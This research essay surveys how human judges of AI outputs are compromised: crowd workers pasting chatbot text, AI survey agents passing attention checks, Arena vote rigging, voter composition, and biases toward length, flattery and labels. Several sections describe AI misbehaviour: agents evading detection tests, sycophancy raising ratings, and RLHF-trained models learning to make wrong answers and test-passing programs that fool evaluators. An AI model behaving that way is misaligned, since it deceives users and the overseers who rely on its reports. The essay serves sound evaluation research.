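Judges who are paid per task can save time by asking a chatbot to do the work. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise research abstracts, recorded their keystrokes and ran software to detect AI text. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), the figure was about 30%. It fell by about half when the researchers asked workers not to use AI and made it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste.

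Those workers had to write something. Choosing the better of two texts takes one click, so judges gain less from a chatbot, unless they use it to avoid reading the texts. Judges who must explain their choices have more reason to use one. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45% of participants in a pilot on Prolific copied or pasted something on an open-ended question. That doesn't prove they used AI, but one answer included the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

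An AI agent can also complete a study on its own once someone launches it. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one from OpenAI's o4-mini. It stayed consistent with an invented age, income and education, typed with plausible mistakes, and passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. Researchers sometimes try to catch AI participants by setting tasks that few people can do, such as writing code in an old programming language, but the agent declined 97.7% of these. It could usually guess a study's hypothesis, and its answers tended to confirm it. In a persuasion study, an agent like this might report a change of mind because the researchers seemed to expect one.

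Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than staying on a paid panel, where companies track a participant's devices and behaviour over many studies. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. A study funded by Prolific supports their view. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not human, compared with about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood replied that outsiders can't check the result because Prolific hasn't given them its detection tool.

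An independent audit in October 2026 found larger differences between panels. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first tried 12 tests on 211 people in person and on several AI agents. They kept the five that caught many agents and almost no people, including typing patterns and instructions in transparent text that only software would read. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one. The failure rate was 6.0% on Prolific, 19.6% on a Qualtrics panel and 41.0% on Mechanical Turk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

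Some of the failures may be people pasting text or looking up answers. The tests may also have missed some agents, but probably not many. One designer who knew the tests in advance built an agent that they never caught. Running it cost $6.23 on a survey that paid $1, so cheating for money is unattractive for now. That cost wouldn't deter someone who wanted a particular result, and it may fall. The tests also weren't designed to catch a person who gets a chatbot's advice and then types an answer.

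### What an AI participant does to a comparison with people

In a Turing test on an online panel, the human witnesses are often paid participants too. Suppose an AI wins 20% of its rounds against real people, but 30% of the human witnesses paste in replies from an equally convincing AI. Interrogators can only guess in those rounds, so the AI's overall win rate rises to 29%. If the AI won 80% of its rounds against real people, its overall rate would fall to 71%. In both cases, the pasted replies make the AI look closer to human than it is.

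Researchers can check written work before using it as a human baseline. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) ran all 456 of its participants' comments through the AI detector Pangram, which classified every one as human. Judges are harder to check because a click leaves no text to analyse.

Judges who secretly hand their task to a chatbot can push a score in either direction. If a fifth of the people asked to find the human's answer in the Strange Stories experiment had used GPT-5 this way, the group's accuracy would have risen from about 55% to 62%, and readers of the study would have overestimated people's skill. On a question of taste, the result would shift towards whatever the chatbot prefers. Judges who consult the same chatbot will also tend to agree with one another, so high agreement could reflect contamination rather than careful reading.

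### Whether screening solves the problem

Researchers who use online judges often reply that attention checks and qualification tests remove the bad ones, and screening does help. When Karpinska and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring day's workers who typically took under 40 seconds, that day's average coherence score for human stories rose from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, Mechanical Turk respondents rated using AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than people tested in person did, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed everyone who had failed an AI test.

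Both of these screens measured how people did the task, but the more common screens do not. A worker's approval rate, for example, depends on earlier clients, who seldom reject anything. An estimated 95% of Mechanical Turk workers have a rate of 98% or more. Karpinska and colleagues tried requiring a rate of 99% and 10,000 approved tasks, and they would still have had to discard 35% of the ratings because workers gave them too quickly. The crowd that Gienapp and colleagues recruited may likewise have been reliable more because they rejected anyone who rushed than because of approval rates.

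Participants can pass an attention check without reading the two essays. AI agents also do well on checks that ask participants to follow an instruction, as Westwood's results show. A qualification test shows what a person can do when a job depends on it, but they may work less carefully afterwards. Someone else may even do the work after the test. Litman, a researcher quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, found people buying and selling Mechanical Turk worker IDs on Facebook.

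Newer checks use tasks that AI agents do badly or differently from people. *Generative Gap Filling* cites a March 2026 study by Çelebi, Exley and colleagues in which 98% of Prolific participants passed a video check, compared with 17% of AI agents. Asking participants whether they are AI can also stop some agents. The browser agents tested for *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) often admitted to being AI and refused surveys meant for people. However, a few words in an agent's instructions can prevent these admissions, and any fixed test becomes less useful once agent designers know about it.

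When judges compare human and AI work, the most relevant check is to hide a pair with a known answer among the real ones, such as a good essay beside a copy with its paragraphs shuffled. A judge who gets this pair wrong either didn't read closely or can't judge coherence. Either way, the researchers learn something about the verdicts they plan to use.

### Volunteers and vote manipulation

Unpaid judges have no reason to rush for money, but they have other motives. The leaderboard Arena, formerly LMArena, offers visitors free access to leading models. A visitor who came for an answer may vote without reading the second one, and faces no penalty for a bad vote. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) found that if 10% of votes are careless or hostile, a model's rank can change by up to five places.

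Other voters may want a particular company to win, and may recognise its unnamed model by its style. Loyal and honest votes look the same in the data, so there is no good estimate of how common loyal votes are. Some people also have money at stake. Polymarket Explorer's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* shows a betting market on the leaderboard's 2026 scores with $89,000 traded, a small sum compared with what a high rank may be worth to an AI company.

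In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the words that models use. The classifiers could recognise a chosen model's answers with about 95% accuracy, even with its name hidden. The researchers then simulated an attacker who votes for that model whenever it appears. Moving a model up one place took fewer than 1,000 votes. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes, and moving one at the bottom up four places took 381.

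Those numbers understate the work. The chosen model appears in few of the pairs, so the attacker would have had to enter about 206,000 prompts to cast the 3,127 votes. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way to use nearly every pair. The leaderboard gives each model a score, and the gap between two scores predicts how often one model beats the other. A vote against a rival therefore lowers the rival's score even when the attacker's model isn't in the pair, which can let the attacker's model overtake it. In one simulation, this method raised a model 15 places, while about 27,000 ordinary votes raised it by one.

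*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested similar methods on about 100,000 real votes. Manipulating under 2% of the votes moved many models two or three places, and manipulating 10% moved some by up to 20. The number of manipulated votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total, so 2% would be about 100,000 votes on Arena's main text leaderboard, which has over five million.

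Fleisig and colleagues also found that someone can manipulate a ranking without casting dishonest votes. One model rose from 33rd to 18th when they added comparisons in Hungarian, a language in which it did well. Every added vote was a real user's preference, and only the choice of questions was biased. A search for dishonest voters wouldn't catch this, so they suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight.

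Huang and colleagues estimate that their attack would cost about $440 if Arena had no defences. Arena already had bot detection and limits on voting, and it worked with the researchers to add logins and further checks. These measures make an attack more expensive but can't stop someone who hires many real people. Arena could also look for users whose votes differ from everyone else's, but an attacker can hide by voting in line with the public ranking whenever the chosen model isn't in the comparison. Publishing slightly wrong rankings would expose that trick but make the leaderboard less accurate.

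In January 2025, at the time of that paper, Arena knew of no attempt to manipulate its rankings. All three groups ran their attacks on old data, so they show only what a manipulator could do. AI companies are well placed to try, since they can log their own models' answers and recognise them later. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) adds that Arena told companies when testing of their models began and under what aliases, which could make manipulation easier.

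### Professionals judging a competitor

Professionals can also have a stake in the result. A novelist or a lawyer may not want a machine to win, and blinding keeps this from affecting their judgments only if they can't tell which work is the machine's. The English teachers in the 2021 study had no such motive, because they didn't know a machine had written any of the stories.

Evidence from judges who compete with AI is indirect. Self-interest could be one more reason why the trained readers recruited by Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided excerpts with a recognisable AI style. But they still preferred the fine-tuned AI's excerpts, which had little of that style.

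*GDPval* graders could also sometimes recognise the AI's work, but the best model still won or tied most comparisons. If graders were biased against AI, its share of wins and ties might have been higher without that bias. Researchers could measure any such bias by giving professionals the same blind pairs and telling a random half of them that an employer will use the results to decide whether to replace staff.

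## Who votes on preference leaderboards

The best-known preference leaderboard started as Chatbot Arena, became LMArena, and took its current name, Arena, in January 2026. It then had more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries, and has since reported more than 10 million, and over 82 million votes in total. The mix of people who vote still affects the results, although with so many voters, one person's whims have little effect.

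### From votes to scores

Arena picks two unnamed models to answer a visitor's prompt. The visitor can vote for the better answer, call it a tie, or say that both are bad, and sees the models' names only after voting. Each vote compares just two models, so Arena needs a formula to combine all the votes into one ranking.

It uses the Bradley–Terry method, which dates from 1952 and gives every competitor a single score. The chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their scores, R_A and R_B:

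P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a vote. A 50-point lead gives the higher-scoring model a 57% chance, a 100-point lead 64%, and a 400-point lead 91%, or odds of ten to one. Chess ratings use the same scale, known as Elo. Software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each model. Adding 100 points to every score would not change these chances, so Arena fixes one model's score and measures the others relative to it. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the model with the fixed score was an older Mixtral model.

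The formula can also rank models that have never been compared directly. If A beats C 64% of the time and C beats B 64% of the time, A is 200 points above B and should beat it 76% of the time. This assumes that all voters have the same odds of preferring one model to another. If groups of voters have different preferences, the scores reflect a mix of those preferences that depends on how many votes each group casts.

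Suppose one group of voters prefers A to B 60% of the time, and another prefers A to B 30% of the time. If the first group casts a share s of the votes, A's win rate is 30% + 30% × s. A leads only when the first group casts more than two-thirds of the votes.

| First group's share of votes | A's win rate | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | +70 |
| 90% | 57% | +49 |
| 67% | 50% | 0 |
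| 50% | 45% | −35 |
| 0% | 30% | −147 |

If the first group's share falls from 90% to 50%, A loses 84 points, even though neither the models nor anyone's preferences have changed. That is more than the 50 points that separated the first and fiftieth models on Arena in May 2026, according to *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026). The pooled score doesn't describe either group well, since a 49-point lead for A understates the first group's preference for it, and the second group prefers the other model.

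### What voters ask

Arena's public data contain little information about its voters. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses a log of 1.8 million votes from April 2023 to August 2024. The log identifies voters only by a scrambled code based on their network address, and doesn't give their age, occupation or country. It contains 491,867 codes, which average fewer than four votes each. In the part of the log the paper analyses most closely, the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes, and 57% of votes were on English prompts. The voter figures are approximate because people in the same office can share a code, and a person who votes at home and at work can have two.

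Voters' prompts give some indication of their interests. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, had GPT-4o sort 18,319 early English-language votes by topic. About 27% concerned engineering and technology, another 10% computer science or AI, and 3.5% health. This suggests that voters leaned technical, at least in Arena's early days.

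Vodrahalli and colleagues also used GPT-4o to guess the reason for each vote. GPT-4 led the overall ranking, but when they counted only the votes that seemed to reward conciseness, GPT-3.5 came first and GPT-4 third. Models that write short answers were bound to do well in that subset, because GPT-4o inferred the reason from the answer that won. Still, the ranking gives an idea of which models voters would choose if they cared mainly about brevity.

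Because voters write the prompts, a change in who votes also changes the test. If more programmers join, the leaderboard gets more programming questions as well as more judges who know whether code works. *3D Arena* (Ebert, 2025) describes a leaderboard that avoids this problem by having voters compare 3D objects that AI systems have made from the same 100 images. If two groups of voters disagreed about the same objects, the difference would have to come from the voters. But 100 images chosen in advance may not resemble what people want to make.

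When rankings differ by language, it is hard to separate the effect of who votes from the effect of what they ask. Moondra and colleagues analysed about 89,000 Arena votes with a clear winner, on prompts in 116 languages, and calculated a ranking for each language family. The top five models overall moved by 5 to 14 places on average. Grok 4, third overall, came last of 52 models on prompts in Afro-Asiatic languages such as Arabic and Hausa.

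These shifts are probably exaggerated. The researchers calculated rankings for groups with as few as 50 votes, too few to place 52 models reliably. They also tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to calculate it, which overstates how well the rankings fit small groups. With 52 adjustable scores, a ranking can fit 50 votes almost perfectly even if the voters share no real preference.

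Even a reliable difference between languages may reflect how well models write each language rather than voters' tastes. If a model writes worse Arabic than English, for example, a bilingual voter would rank it lower when asking questions in Arabic. This could also explain the earlier finding that adding Hungarian votes raised one model from 33rd to 18th.

The French government runs a leaderboard of this kind. *compar:IA* (2026) acknowledges that the leaderboard's results depend on the prompts, the user population and who chooses to take part, and recommends treating the ranking as indicative.

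### Voters recruited by age, ethnicity and politics

For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited voters instead of waiting for volunteers. Their leaderboard, HUMAINE, compared 28 models using votes from 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. The voters came from 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics. All three researchers work at Prolific, which supplied the participants and sells access to samples like this one.

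Participants chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns. They then picked a winner or declared a tie, overall and on four narrower qualities. The researchers extended the Bradley–Terry formula to give each model a basic score plus an adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group. They weighted the groups to match census figures so that none counted for more than its share of the population.

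Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain.

Voters agreed more about the leader. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with an estimated 95.6% probability of being the best, and older voters in both countries ranked it first. Many lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so small chance differences could have moved them several places.

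Chance doesn't easily explain why age mattered most. The researchers divided people into fewer age groups than ethnic or political ones, so the age groups were larger on average and chance should have affected their rankings less. But participants chose their own topics, so older and younger people may have asked about different things. The 2.8-place figure therefore doesn't measure how much age groups would disagree about the same answers.

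Gemini 2.5 Pro also came first in the Arena votes that Moondra and colleagues analysed, which covered many models from the same period. The two leaderboards differed more below first place. DeepSeek V3 came second on HUMAINE and Magistral Medium was in the group just behind it, but neither made the top ten on Arena. Differences between the voters may explain only part of this, because HUMAINE had fewer models and required longer conversations. Its participants also asked about different things, most often health (12.9% of conversations).

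Even a representative group of voters can't judge qualities that their questions to the models don't bring out. When Petrova and colleagues asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, participants called a tie 65% of the time, compared with 10% when asked which was better overall. A chat about recipes or football would seldom reveal a difference in safety, though the models may also have been equally safe.

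### Voters who become harder to please

Results can also change because the same voters raise their standards. Chen and colleagues looked for this in 1.26 million Arena votes on models that stayed the same, either because the company had fixed that version or because anyone could download the model. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average share was 17.1%. Fourteen pairs were compared often in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose for all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

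Fussier newcomers don't explain the whole increase. Among voters the researchers could follow for at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month. A much smaller group judged the same pair again more than a month later and also became harsher. Newcomers were also harsher from their first vote, by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived.

The share rose by 1.30 points a month even on easy English prompts, which makes it less likely that harder questions explain the rise. The log doesn't include prompt text, so the researchers couldn't check whether voters had changed their questions in subtler ways.

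Voters' choices between two answers were much steadier. The stronger model won about two-thirds of the votes that had a clear winner, and this share showed no trend in 2024. The analysis begins in May 2023, and the share fell over the first months, when there were few votes and few models.

Absolute verdicts, such as "both are bad", can change while relative verdicts stay the same, because voters judge whether an answer is acceptable against a remembered standard that changes with experience. To choose the better of two answers, they can compare the two on the screen. Suppose a voter would score two answers 6 and 5 out of 10 and accepts anything that scores at least 5. The voter picks the first answer. After a year of using better chatbots, the same voter accepts only answers that score at least 7, and votes "both are bad". Voters who do choose between the two should still prefer the first,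 since it is still the better answer.

Voters seem to change their standards slowly, since seeing a strong model in one contest didn't make them harsher in the next. It's unclear from the votes whether people had come to expect more or become better at noticing faults. The average could also have stayed steady because changes in individual pairs cancelled out.

Rising standards can still shrink the gaps between scores. Some ratings, including those that Chen and colleagues calculated, count "both are bad" as a tie, which moves both models' win rates towards 50%. Suppose the stronger model wins two-thirds of the votes that pick a winner. If those votes fall from 64% to 50% of the total, about the same drop as in 2024, its lead shrinks from 75 points to 58. The order stays the same, but a reader might think the weaker model was catching up.

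The researchers tested a way to correct for rising standards. For each of 18 frequently judged models, they measured the monthly change in "both are bad" votes on unchanged pairs of other models, then subtracted that from the change for the model itself. The correction reduced the average rise in these votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Without it, 17 of the 18 models would have seemed to get worse, although none had changed.

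When people judge whether AI work is good enough, their ratings probably need a similar correction before anyone compares them across years. Choices between AI work and human work should need it less, though Chen and colleagues studied only pairs of AI models. Their data end in August 2024, so people's standards may have risen faster or levelled off since then.

### When two votes change the leader

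Huang, Shen and colleagues looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change a leaderboard's top model. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4.

In each of those two votes, one of the GPT-4 versions lost to a model ranked 43rd or lower. Such a loss affects the scores more than a loss to an equally rated model, because the formula gives it a very low probability. The cause may be an unusual question, an unusual voter, or someone clicking the wrong button.

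Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The finding mainly shows that the two models were practically tied. The same test on 109,892 professional basketball games, which are decided by score rather than by votes, found that removing 17 games could change the top team. A close race can therefore make a ranking fragile even when every result is correct.

| Source of the ranking | Who decided each contest | Removals that changed first place | Share of contests |
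|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Public voters | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Basketball | The score | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Search Arena | Public voters | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI models | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The ranking from MT-bench, which compares six models on 80 prepared questions, was much more robust than those from the public leaderboards. Huang, Shen and colleagues think the likely reasons are its expert judges and carefully written questions. But the MT-bench ranking was also fairly robust when AI models did the judging, so the questions, or wider gaps in performance between the six models, probably explain much of the difference.

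Arena publishes confidence intervals with its scores, which help readers see when models are nearly tied. But even in a ranking based on such intervals, Huang, Shen and colleagues found cases in which removing a few votes made a model lose sole first place.

### Leaderboards for experts

In November 2025, LMArena added a ranking based only on the hardest prompts from expert users. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares this ranking with the general one, using December 2025 data and adjusting for answer style.

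| Model | General score | Expert score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 |

The two models were almost level in the general ranking. In the expert ranking, Opus led by 105 points, so it would be expected to win about 65% of contests between them.

LMArena's expert ranking uses different questions as well as different voters, so the experts' judgment may not explain why its results differ. Models that reason at length before answering gained a median of 15 points in the expert ranking, while other models lost a median of 9. Harder questions could produce that pattern regardless of who voted. LMArena could test the effect of expertise by showing the same pairs of answers to experts and to other voters.

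Arena also publishes rankings for different occupations, again by selecting prompts. A ranking for legal prompts, for example, shows which models do well on legal questions, but the voters may not be lawyers.

In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowing a voter's profession helped predict their vote. They analysed 108,176 prompts for side-by-side comparisons from Scale Showdown, a leaderboard whose voters are contributors to the AI data company Scale, and took each voter's profession from their résumé.

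Adding profession improved the measure of fit by 393, compared with about 209 expected by chance alone. Controlling for the topic of the prompt reduced the improvement to 305, still more than chance would explain. The part beyond chance fell by about half, which suggests that much of the apparent effect of profession came from people in different jobs asking about different topics.

The remaining effect may not be purely a difference in judgment, because professionals also asked harder questions within the same field. Gu and colleagues classed 51% of legal professionals' questions about law as highly difficult, and 61% of medical professionals' questions about medicine. The statistical test doesn't show how large the effect is, because with so many votes it can detect even small differences in preference. On coding tasks, software engineers gave all four Claude 4.5 models higher scores than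 other voters did, but the engineers had also written their own prompts.

Some subjects need expert voters because other people couldn't check the answers. *SciArena* (2025) describes a leaderboard for questions about scientific literature whose first voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications. The site has since opened to the public and counts votes from users who agree to its terms and pass checks for anomalous voting. Someone can pass those checks without knowing the science.

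### What more votes can't fix

Supporters of open leaderboards argue that individual quirks cancel out over many votes, which is true of quirks that differ from voter to voter. LMArena has said that anonymous contests, changing prompts and rotating users reduce bias. Anonymity does stop voters from choosing a model for its famous name, unless they recognise its style.

Collecting more votes doesn't remove a preference that many voters share. In the two-group example, A leads by 49 points when the first group casts 90% of the votes. The margin of error is about 7 points with 10,000 votes and 0.7 with a million. Both ranges are far from −35, the result if the groups voted in equal numbers. Bringing in new users helps only if they make the voters more like the population the ranking is supposed to describe.

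If Arena knew which group each voter belonged to, it could weight the votes. To make a 90:10 split count as an even one, it would have to count each vote from the smaller group nine times as much as a vote from the larger group. That would give the correct −35, but 10,000 weighted votes would be only about as precise as 3,600 unweighted ones.

Weighting doesn't help if a group hardly votes, or if its voters aren't typical of the group. A 70-year-old who compares chatbots for fun may want different things from most people that age. HUMAINE has a milder version of this problem, since all its participants take part in paid online studies.

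A large number of votes is the best reason to trust a leaderboard when the voters are the people whose preferences matter. A company building a general chatbot for enthusiasts could reasonably rely on Arena. A hospital choosing between two models to answer patients' questions would probably learn more from 400 votes by its own patients, on questions they had asked, than from Arena. The margin of error would be about five percentage points, and medical staff would still have to check whether the answers were correct.

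## What sways judges, and systems tuned to please them

Judges who can't check an answer often choose by how it looks and sounds. Anyone who collects enough of their verdicts can learn which presentation they prefer and build a system that produces it.

### Length and formatting

Length predicts Arena votes better than any other feature of presentation that the site's researchers have measured. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues (2025) estimated how strongly several features were linked to winning. The coefficient was 0.24 for length and at most 0.03 for headings, lists and bold type.

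Longer answers may also contain more information, so this doesn't show that voters like padding. To separate length from content, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had an AI model rewrite answers so that mainly one feature changed, for example by adding redundant phrases. For each feature, three people compared the two versions in each of 100 pairs. AI judges and reward models, which predict human verdicts, chose the padded version about 60% of the time. People leaned slightly against the exaggerated features, with an average correlation of −0.12 across length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Much of long answers' advantage on Arena may therefore come from their content.

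The preference for longer answers also varies between sets of human judgments. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, people preferred longer answers most often in Hindi, rating the longer one more relevant 85.6% of the time. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), preferred answers were barely longer than rejected ones, averaging 956 characters against 940. The two sets differ in their answers as well as their judges, so the judges' taste may explain only part of the contrast.

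Judges can also prefer answers with factual errors to answers that are too short or ungrammatical. Wu and Aji (2025) found this in *Style Over Substance*, where crowd workers, experts and AI models rated answers with deliberate flaws. Scoring qualities such as accuracy separately improved the AI models' evaluations but brought no significant improvement among crowd workers, who may not have the knowledge to check accuracy even when asked to rate it.

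Lists improve an answer's chances of being chosen more clearly than padding does. In 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train reward models, people chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none. The controlled rewrites suggest that content doesn't fully explain this preference. Reward models strongly favoured the list versions, and the human majority disagreed with the models on only about 15% of those pairs. A list can make the same facts easier to find, so readers who prefer one aren't necessarily making a mistake.

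### Tone and flattery

On Arena, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But enthusiastic answers may also be longer, and the coefficient for a very positive tone was only 0.03 once the analysis included length and formatting. Emojis made almost no difference. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, which Chen, Chiang and colleagues think reflects requests such as "Roast me".

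There is less evidence about whether confidence sways judges. *compar:IA* says that voters may favour confident answers over cautious ones, but gives no effect size. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which people approved assertive but flawed answers. In its own experiment, one evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

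Flattering judges can raise a model's ratings. In two experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), one with hypothetical conversations and one with live chats, participants rated a sycophantic model's answers 9% higher in quality than those of a less agreeable model. They also placed more trust in the sycophantic model's competence and morality, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again.

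Bharadwaj and colleagues found no such preference. People chose the flattering version about half the time, while AI judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time. But these people were reading replies to opinions the researchers had generated, such as the view that modern art is lazy, so the flattery wasn't aimed at them. Outside raters may therefore miss how much a flattering model appeals to its own users.

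### Who the judge thinks wrote it

In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024), Mechanical Turk workers read pairs of texts, one by a person and one by an AI. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels and some saw the labels swapped.

| Task | Human text chosen, no labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Summarising | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
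| Persuasive writing | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

The human text's share was 32 to 37 percentage points lower with swapped labels than with correct ones, although the texts were the same. Some workers may have barely read the texts and so relied mostly on the labels.

A forced choice can't show whether people favour human work or penalise AI work. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 Prolific workers rated the logic of news comments one at a time, from 1 to 5. Comments with fallacies averaged 3.35 when the label said a human had written them, 2.53 when it said an AI had, and 2.40 with no label. Sound comments got similar ratings under every label. The "human" label therefore made people more lenient towards bad arguments, while the "AI" label changed little. People who saw a label crediting a human, with or without AI help, also finished about three minutes sooner,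 which suggests they read less critically.

The three AI models that Nahar and colleagues tested gave much the same ratings whatever the label. But AI models aren't neutral judges in general, because they tend to favour flattery, and some favour length more than people do. In *PRIMEAPE*, GPT-4o-mini's preference for longer answers exceeded the human preference by 11.3 points, though two smaller models favoured length slightly less than people did.

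Expertise can change which features matter to people, as with the trained readers who avoided recognisable AI style in the literary comparison.

### Style control

Leaderboards can try to remove the effect of presentation statistically. Arena's basic formula explains each vote by the gap between two models' scores. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for differences in style between the two answers. With length as the only style feature, the formula is:

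log-odds that A wins = (β_A − β_B) + γ × z

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Here β is a model's strength and γ is how much voters reward length. Dividing by the total length makes a 20-word difference matter a lot between answers of 20 and 40 words, but hardly at all between answers of 500 and 520. Software estimates β and γ together from the votes, and can separate them because a model's answers vary in length from one prompt to the next.

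Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, a log-odds of about 0.4, and A's answers are always three times as long as B's, so z is 0.5. If γ is 0.8, length accounts for 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which is A's whole lead, so the two models get equal adjusted scores.

The full version also adjusts for headings, lists and bold type. When Arena introduced it, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

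*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) had already made a similar correction to a leaderboard with an AI judge. The correction raised the leaderboard's correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, which suggests that the AI judge had favored longer answers more than Arena's voters did.

Li and colleagues note that length may correlate with quality, so controlling for style can take away credit a model deserves. Working through a problem step by step, for example, can make an answer both longer and more accurate. They propose randomised trials to measure the effect of length itself.

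The adjustment also covers only the features that someone has thought to measure. When Chen, Chiang and colleagues added tone and emojis to it, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 fell and Claude 3.7 rose. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also adjusts for loading time, since voters may prefer faster answers regardless of content. None of these adjustments covers false confidence or agreement with the user.

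The formula also doesn't allow for voters with different tastes. If half the voters like long answers and the other half dislike them equally, γ is near zero and the adjustment has almost no effect, even though length sways every voter. An adjusted score estimates how the same voters would choose between answers of equal length and format, so it can't show what other voters would choose.

### How a blind spot becomes a target

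Most developers train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare or rate answers, and developers train a reward model to predict those judgments, because asking people about every answer would be too expensive. They then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model learns the judges' habits as well as their standards, and the chatbot learns whatever raises the score.

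Reward models can exaggerate judges' biases or acquire ones that the judges don't have. In the rewritten pairs used by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices, compared with −0.12 for people's. *From Lists to Emojis* found that biasing less than 1% of the training data was enough to give a reward model a significant bias towards a format.

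Errors that judges miss are a more serious problem than formats they like. Suppose judges catch 90% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones. If half of a model's wrong answers contain an obvious error and half a subtle one, the judges approve 45% of them. Training on their verdicts penalises the obvious errors far more often. If the model ends up giving just as many wrong answers, but all with subtle errors, the judges will approve 80% of them, so its approval rate will rise without any gain in accuracy.

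Wen and colleagues looked for this effect in 2024 with two small models. They hired 35 people through the freelance site Upwork, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. These evaluators had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage. Ten computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to check a program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

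| Task and training signal | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. The evaluators spent at least as long on the later answers, so carelessness doesn't explain the increase. The training signal for programming imitated the students' habit of checking programs with a few simple tests. After training, the models' wrong programs often passed the students' tests and were harder to read.

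Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) cast doubt on the cause in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that training had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the reading questions were unanswerable. The reward models didn't see the passages at all. The chatbot could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

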